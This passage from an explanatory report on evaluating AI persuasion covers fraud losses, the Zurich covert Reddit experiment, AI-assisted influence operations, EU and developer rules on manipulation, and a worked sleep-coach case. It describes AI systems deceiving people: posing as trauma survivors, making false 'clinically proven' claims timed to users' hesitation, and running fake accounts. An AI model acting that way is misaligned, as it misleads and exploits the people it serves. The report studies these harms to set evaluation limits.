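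The average loss in an AI-related complaint was about $39,900, almost the same as the $39,100 or so in the average fraud complaint. The average for all complaints was only $20,700, but many of those concern crimes other than fraud, so the difference doesn't show that AI doubles what a victim loses. If AI is making fraud worse, these figures suggest that it does so by adding victims rather than by increasing each victim's loss.

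Reports of scams that used language models can't show how many victims the models added, because a gang that now uses a model might have defrauded the same people using human writers.

The figures for AI are also unreliable, because some victims never learn that a machine wrote to them and others may mistake a person's voice for AI, as many listeners did in the voice study. The total is almost certainly too low. Gallup notes that official figures miss people who don't know where to report a scam or are reluctant to. AP-NORC's *Fifty-eight percent of adults report receiving scam attempts daily* (2026) describes a survey in which 17 per cent of American adults had at some time given money to a scammer, far more than a million people a year would suggest.

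Totals also don't show how much a loss harms the victim. Americans aged 60 or over reported losing $7.7 billion in 2025, according to AARP, an organisation for older people. A retired person has little time to earn the money back, so an evaluator should record losses as a share of savings as well as in dollars.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Deception can be wrong even when nobody loses money. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their view. The forum banned undisclosed AI comments, and its members didn't know they were part of an experiment.

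In some comments, the AI posed as a male survivor of rape, a trauma counsellor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some replies, another model first guessed the user's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts. In their instructions, the researchers also falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent. These instructions show that the researchers planned the deception, which an evaluator who read only the comments could have blamed on the model.

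In an unpublished draft, the researchers reported that the AI earned deltas at three to six times the human rate. This is weak evidence of superhuman persuasion. The researchers did not randomly assign posts to human or AI commenters, and people on the forum choose which posts to answer. People also often write a quick remark, while the AI wrote a full reply every time. A delta shows only that someone publicly conceded a point, not that they still held the new view a week later.

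The researchers argued that the question was important and that asking for consent would have made a realistic test impossible. They had checked each comment for harmful content before posting it. Psychologists sometimes mislead volunteers, but those volunteers have agreed to take part in a study and normally learn the truth at the end. The Reddit users had not agreed to take part, and some had discussed painful experiences with someone who did not exist. The moderators made the experiment public in April 2025. The university issued a warning to the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish.

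Costello and colleagues' experiments show that a less deceptive design was possible. Their participants knew they were talking to an AI, had read that its information might be inaccurate, and received a correction before they left. This design can't measure how people react to a hidden AI on a public forum. To study that, researchers could recruit volunteers to a private forum and tell them that some members may be AI systems, though this would make them more suspicious than usual.

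### Influence operations and their reach

Governments and hired firms that run covert influence operations don't ask their targets for consent. In May 2024, OpenAI reported that it had stopped five covert operations that used its models to write or translate political posts. They came from Russia, China, Iran and a company in Israel. OpenAI rated their reach on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1, for posts that stay within one community on one platform, to 6, for operations that provoke a change in policy or a call for violence. None of the five scored above 2. Three months later, OpenAI reported an Iranian operation that had written about the American election. Most of the operation's social media posts received few or no likes, shares or comments.

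Anthropic reported a more elaborate case in 2025. A commercial operation had used Claude to run more than 100 fake accounts and to decide when they should like or comment on other people's posts. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, but none of their posts went viral.

These results fit the political experiment in which eight weeks of covert argument barely changed opinions. But companies can report only the operations they catch, and the best-hidden ones may also reach the most people. Likes and comments are a poor measure of influence too, because people can read and believe a post without reacting to it. An evaluator would want the platform's count of real users who saw the posts, and a survey comparing those users' beliefs with those of similar people who had not seen them.

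AI can help a propaganda operation without making its articles more persuasive. In *Generative propaganda* (2025), Wack and colleagues studied DCWeekly, a Russian-linked website that began using an OpenAI model to rewrite news. They found that the site then published more articles on a wider range of subjects. Readers in a survey found the new articles about as persuasive and credible as the old ones.

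Most of those articles probably had little influence. But in late 2023, DCWeekly published a false story that associates of Ukraine's president had bought two yachts with American aid, and members of the US Congress repeated it while debating further aid. An average of likes per article would not have shown this, so an evaluator also has to trace where an operation's most successful stories ended up.

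## Turning the measurements into a verdict

An evaluation usually produces mixed results. A chatbot may give sound advice but also sell many people something they regret buying and tell one user in a hundred something false. Someone then has to decide whether to release, restrict or forbid it.

### Three kinds of rule

A ban on certain means of persuasion applies whether or not the persuasion works. If the ban covers invented deadlines, a chatbot breaks it by inventing one, even if nobody hurries. Such a ban targets process harm, and an evaluator can often apply it from transcripts alone. But it misses harm done by honest means, such as giving a well-argued diet plan to someone who is already underweight. It also requires agreement on what counts as manipulative, and the human labellers in Google DeepMind's study often disagreed about difficult replies.

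A limit on expected damage covers honest and dishonest persuasion alike:

expected damage = people exposed × chance that each is harmed × average loss

If a chatbot reaches two million people and one in 1,000 loses $500, the expected damage is $1 million. This figure excludes failed attempts, and some harms, such as a changed vote, have no agreed price. It also doesn't show whether the people who lost money could afford to.

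A capability threshold applies to what a model could do if someone misused it. Developers can test models against it before release and hold back dangerous ones. But it doesn't catch harmful products built on ordinary models. For example, a companion app doesn't need an advanced model to write "before you go, I want to say one more thing" to keep a user from leaving.

Most of the rules now in force combine two of these approaches, usually by adding a condition about damage.

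### The European ban on manipulative techniques

The EU AI Act's *Chapter II* lists banned practices, starting with manipulation. Article 5(1)(a) covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The ban applies only to systems that meet all of these conditions, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur explains in *Prohibited practices*. A related ban on exploiting people's vulnerabilities, such as those due to age or disability, has the same harm condition.

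The word "purposefully" leaves it unclear whether the ban covers a sales chatbot that learned in training to make false claims, although nobody wanted it to. The European Commission's guidelines on the bans give the example of a general-purpose chatbot that itself uses manipulative and deceptive techniques likely to cause significant harm. The Commission expects the provider to prevent this before launch through safe design, technical safeguards and clear information for users. Businesses that build on the chatbot must not bypass those safeguards.

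Under the guidelines, a fraudster can't escape the bans by claiming that he was using a chatbot privately, because criminal activity doesn't count as purely personal use. Releasing a system under an open-source licence doesn't exempt it either. Evaluators have more freedom, because the Act excludes systems built solely for scientific research, and the Commission gives studies of how people respond to deceptive AI as an example. The exclusion doesn't cover testing a product in real-world conditions, so a company can't use it to justify trying out a manipulative sales chatbot on its customers.

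The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but left the ban on manipulation unchanged. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the changes, explains that the amendment postponed duties for high-risk systems but withdrew nothing already in force. The amendment also added two bans to Article 5, concerning AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material. These apply from 2 December 2026, according to a law firm's summary, Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

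### Harmful manipulation in the EU code of practice

Companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models can sign a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Fortune (2025) reported that members of the European Parliament feared the draft code would make testing for manipulation optional. The final code requires signatories to assess harmful manipulation, along with three other risks: cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

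The concern here is large-scale manipulation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with the code, describes the risk as strategic distortion of human behaviour and mentions influence operations and election interference. A shopping assistant that hides a commission is unlikely to qualify. Akbulut and colleagues observe that both Article 5 and the code define harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. They argue that testing before release must also cover process harm, because at that stage a developer can observe what a model writes but not what happens to its users.

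### Google DeepMind's threshold

Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. Under version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, a model reaches the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change what people believe and do, in identified high-stakes contexts, over the course of their interactions with it. It must also be reasonable to expect this to result in additional harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI.

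The company tests for this with what it calls early warning evaluations. If a model reaches an alert level set below the threshold, experts inside and outside the company assess how close the model is to it and what should be done. A model that reaches the threshold itself needs safeguards, such as further training, monitoring and blocking of abusive accounts. Staff must then write a safety case, which is a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal body must approve the safety case before any wide release.

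Google DeepMind (2026) linked the threshold to its nine experiments, which are much better evidence of changes in belief and behaviour than of severe harm. The framework also gives no figure for "substantially" or "severe", so two careful readers could disagree about whether the same results show that the model reached the threshold. The company acknowledges this uncertainty by labelling the threshold exploratory.

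Google DeepMind also tracks a lower level for biological and similar weapons, at which a model could contribute to significant but not severe harm, but it has no such level for manipulation. Its manipulation threshold concerns misuse by people, so it doesn't obviously cover a model that manipulates users without anyone intending it.

When deciding whether to release a model, Google DeepMind may take into account that other public models are just as capable and have weaker safeguards, because its own release would then add little risk. That is reasonable for a single decision by one company. But if every developer reasons this way, each can point to the others, and the weakest safeguards in the industry become the standard.

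### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

In the first version of its safety framework, from 2023, OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. It dropped persuasion in April 2025. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets five criteria for tracking a risk. There must be a plausible route to harm, and tests must be able to measure the relevant capability. The harm must be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be harm that people could not already cause without frontier AI, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

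OpenAI's stated reason is that persuasion doesn't fit these criteria. It adds that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as laws on labelling AI-made content. It says it will deal with persuasion through its conduct rules, a ban on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

The company doesn't go through the criteria one by one. Randomised trials can show how far a model moves people, so measurement is not the main obstacle. The difficulty is connecting a shift of a few points to thousands of deaths. Severity is the hardest criterion to meet. Losses from all online crime reported to the FBI in 2025 came to $20.9 billion, so even losses several times larger would fall short of hundreds of billions. The last criterion can be argued either way, because changed opinions often fade within months, but nobody can take back a vote cast in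 the meantime.

Fortune found that experts were split over the new framework as a whole, with some praising its clearer risk categories. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a review on the forum LessWrong, calls the removal of persuasion the one big change its author is "definitely not okay with". The author also objects, when discussing autonomy, to guarding only against threats that someone can describe in detail. That objection also applies to persuasion, which could contribute to many disasters without being the sole cause of any.

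Harmful manipulation returned to OpenAI's published rules in May 2026, when the company issued its Frontier Governance Framework to meet European and Californian requirements. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach. The newer framework sets a lower threshold for severe harm, which includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. All the AI-related fraud reported to the FBI in 2025 came to $893 million, which would fall below that threshold even if it were counted as one incident.

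OpenAI describes three tiers of capability for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. It has none for manipulation, and says it is still at an early stage of working out how to assess that risk. It prefers monitoring after release to testing before it. That makes sense for influence operations, which are easier to recognise from a network of accounts than from a single reply. But monitoring starts only once people are exposed, and a log rarely shows that a user has come to believe something false. Without tiers, it is also unclear what test result would lead OpenAI to hold back a model. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (August 2026) reported that the company was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework.

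### Developers' rules of conduct

Developers also publish rules for how their models should behave in ordinary conversations. OpenAI's Model Spec prohibits using the company's products to manipulate political views. Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Claude should influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument, and not by exploiting psychological weaknesses or biases. The constitution also allows a business that builds a product on Claude to limit what Claude does, but not to turn it against the users it is serving.

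Most of these rules govern how a model persuades, so a model can break them without harming anyone. They are also promises that the companies who wrote them can change. A written rule doesn't show how a model behaves either. Claude, for example, readily promotes conspiracy theories when instructed to. Evaluators can still use the rules by turning each one into a test and publishing how often the model breaks it.

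### Small harms to many people

Suppose a chatbot deceives 2,000 people into wasting $20 each. Together they lose $40,000, which could be one person's life savings, but no individual has suffered what most people would call significant harm. Critics of the significant-harm condition can argue that it overlooks a distinctive feature of AI persuasion, which is that one system can talk to millions of people. Akbulut and colleagues had a similar concern, and measured minor harms in their experiments partly because these could add up to serious harm across a society.

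The Act's wording could allow small harms to be added together. Article 5 mentions harm to a "group of persons" as well as to individuals, and the introductory recitals include harms that accumulate over time. It is much less clear how a court would count 2,000 small losses.

The case for keeping the harm condition is that companies need to know before launch what the law forbids. Breaking Article 5 can lead to a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Without the condition, a company might risk that fine because its shopping assistant exaggerated how fast a product was selling. Cautious companies might also withdraw useful systems, such as a coach whose users have asked it to nag them about smoking. A regulator with a limited budget would have to choose among thousands of trivial cases, and businesses could not predict which ones it would pursue.

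A practice that falls outside Article 5 can still be illegal. The European Commission stresses that other EU law still applies, including consumer law, which can deal with many small losses from misleading sales. The objection is therefore weakest for purchases. It is stronger where no other law fits well, for example when a chatbot slightly slants millions of answers about politics or pressures lonely users to stay a few more minutes.

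A reasonable compromise would be to keep the condition for the heaviest fines but count harm across everyone affected, and to publish the figure at which a group's losses become significant. Companies could then work out in advance whether they would reach it. This would not help with slanted political answers, because nobody could put a figure on the harm they do. A ban on specific methods would suit those better.

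### From several results to one decision

Evaluators should set the limits before they see the results. Otherwise a company that has already paid for a launch can easily decide that two regretted purchases per hundred users are acceptable.

Each context also needs its own verdict. If a coach scored 90 out of 100 for its advice and 20 for honesty, the average of 55 would describe neither well, and better advice could raise it while the coach kept lying. A failure on honesty should stop the dishonest part of the product, whatever the other scores are.

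For possible harms, the evaluator should compare the limit with the bad end of the confidence interval, not the middle. The safety margin should be wider for harms that are harder to undo. Evaluators should be similarly cautious about results from tests before release, because users may get more out of a model than the testers did. For this reason, OpenAI treats the result of any single capability test as a lower bound on what the model can do.

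A good result on either manipulative cues or a trial with people can't offset a bad result on the other. Agreement between several model judges should count as a single piece of evidence.

Release is justified when the system passes every applicable test with a margin. Restriction is right when a specific change would fix the fault, or when the evidence is too weak for a full launch but strong enough for a small one with refunds and close monitoring. An evaluator should recommend forbidding a system when its purpose is harmful, as with a chatbot built to pose as people's grandchildren, or when no available fix works.

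Whoever decides whether to release a model should not profit from the release. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group can recommend release, ask for more evidence or propose other conditions, but the company's leadership makes the final decision, with oversight from the board's safety committee. An outside evaluator can't overrule a company either, but can publish the limits, the results and the reasoning so that others can see if the company ignored them.

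### The sleep coach: three verdicts

The hypothetical company behind the sleep coach now wants to offer it to 100,000 people in the United States and Europe. It has cut the price of the supplement to $20 a bottle. It still mentions the commission only in the terms of use, and the seller still takes back only unopened bottles. All the figures below are invented.

The evaluator starts with the commercial case. In the trial, the coach raised the share of people who bought the supplement by 8 percentage points compared with a neutral page. Among 100,000 users, that means 8,000 extra purchases, worth $160,000. To find out how many were unwelcome, the evaluator tells buyers in both groups about the commission and asks whether they would like to undo the purchase. In the coach group, 5 per cent of people bought the supplement and then wanted to undo the purchase, compared with 3 per cent in the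 page group. Among 100,000 users, that difference means 2,000 extra regretted purchases, worth $40,000, or a quarter of the extra sales.

With 1,000 people in each group, the 95 per cent interval for that difference runs from 0.3 to 3.7 points, so the loss could be as high as $74,000. The top of the interval is well above the evaluator's preset limit of one regretted purchase per 100 users. The coach also fails two other tests, because it doesn't make its sales motive visible or give users an easy way out. The commercial verdict is that the coach, in its present form, must not recommend the supplement.

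To judge the health effect, the evaluator compared the selling coach's users with a third group, who used the same coach with the supplement removed. The selling coach's users fell asleep one minute sooner on average, with an interval from four minutes later to six minutes sooner. The evaluator had decided beforehand that a gain of less than ten minutes was not worth having, so persuading people to buy the supplement has no health benefit that could justify it.

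The supplement may still work. Three in ten users bought it, so if it had helped each of them fall asleep ten minutes sooner, the average for the whole group would have improved by only three minutes. Testing the supplement itself would take a placebo-controlled trial. The coach's free advice needs a separate verdict. If it helped people more than a leaflet did and monitoring found no injuries or delayed treatment, the advice passes even though the sales pitch fails.

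The deception verdict depends on the claim that the supplement is "clinically proven", which the coach made in 1 per cent of conversations. If each user has one conversation, 1,000 people will hear it. Only a fifth of all users hesitated over the price, but the evaluator finds that nine in ten of these claims came after a user had done so. Random errors would not follow that pattern, so the claim counts as deceptive. The coach fails even if none of the 1,000 people buys anything, and even though 99 per cent of its conversations did not include the claim.

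Article 5 probably would not ban this coach, because a loss of $20 is hard to call significant harm. The ban could apply if the false claim led people with a serious sleep disorder to put off treatment. The harm is also far less than the severe harm that Google DeepMind and OpenAI have in mind. Consumer law fits much better because the company misled people about a fact that mattered to their purchase.

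| Fix | Commercial verdict | Health verdict | Deception verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the commission in the chat, just before the link | Passes on visibility if users understand it; regretted purchases need measuring again | No change | Still fails because of the false claim, though users no longer mistake the recommendation for impartial advice |
| Refund opened bottles for 60 days | Passes on undoing the purchase, if buyers know about the offer | No change | No change |
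| Let the coach describe the evidence only in a fixed, accurate text | Passes on truthfulness | No change | Passes if new tests find no false claims |
| Remove the supplement | No sale left to judge | Passes on the strength of the advice | Passes if the advice is honest |

Disclosure alone would probably not be enough, because the warning and labels had little effect in the Princeton book experiments. A refund helps only the buyers who find out that the clinical proof doesn't exist.

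The company also has to show that the fixed text works. As with the physiotherapy robot, 300 clean runs would not rule out a failure rate of about 1 per cent, which is the coach's present rate. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, the company would need about 30,000 clean conversations. Simulated users make a test of that size affordable, provided that many of them hesitate over the price.

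The overall verdict is to restrict the coach. The company can offer the sleep advice to all 100,000 people now, without offering the supplement. It can bring the supplement back after making the first three fixes and passing a new trial, but only as a clearly commercial offer that doesn't promise better sleep. If the company can't make money on those terms, it can settle all three verdicts by removing the supplement permanently.

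### Criteria, evidence and grounds for stopping

The table divides the behavioural context into health, politics and education, because success means something different in each. A case that belongs to two contexts has to meet the criteria in both rows.

| Context | Criteria | Evidence needed | Grounds for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | Buyers know who pays; claims are true and complete; the product suits the need at a fair price; leaving is easy | Randomised comparison with a shop listing; questions about who pays; a second choice after disclosure; product checks by judges who don't know about the payment | A hidden payment; a false claim that affects the choice; more regretted purchases than the limit allows; pressure on people who try to leave |
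| Health | The goal is the patient's own or clearly in their interest; claims match medical evidence; the system accepts a refusal | Randomised comparison with a leaflet or usual care; measured conduct or health; clinicians' review of transcripts; a record of harms in every group | Urging someone on after a new symptom or a clear refusal; advice against emergency care; serious harm linked to the system; risk without any benefit |
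| Politics | Accurate claims; one standard for all parties; a visible sponsor; privacy; no undue concentration of influence | Fact-checks for each side; matched requests about rival candidates; tests with real users' accounts; data on how many people use the system and who controls it | Covert persuasion; false voting information; consistently lower accuracy for one side; passing conversations to a campaign without permission |
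| Education | Learning that lasts without the tutor; pupils can give reasons and, on disputed questions, the best opposing case | A later test with the tutor switched off; opinions before and after; pupils' response to new evidence; review by experts who disagree | Worse unaided work than with ordinary lessons; marks for holding a disputed opinion; shaming or threats |
| Deceptive | No false belief that serves the system's goal, whether it comes from a lie, an omission or a false identity | Rates of attempts, refusals and false claims; the same questions without the goal; whole conversations over time; victims' losses as a share of savings | A pattern of false claims that serves the goal; posing as a human or a professional to win trust; any design for fraud, even if nobody falls for it |
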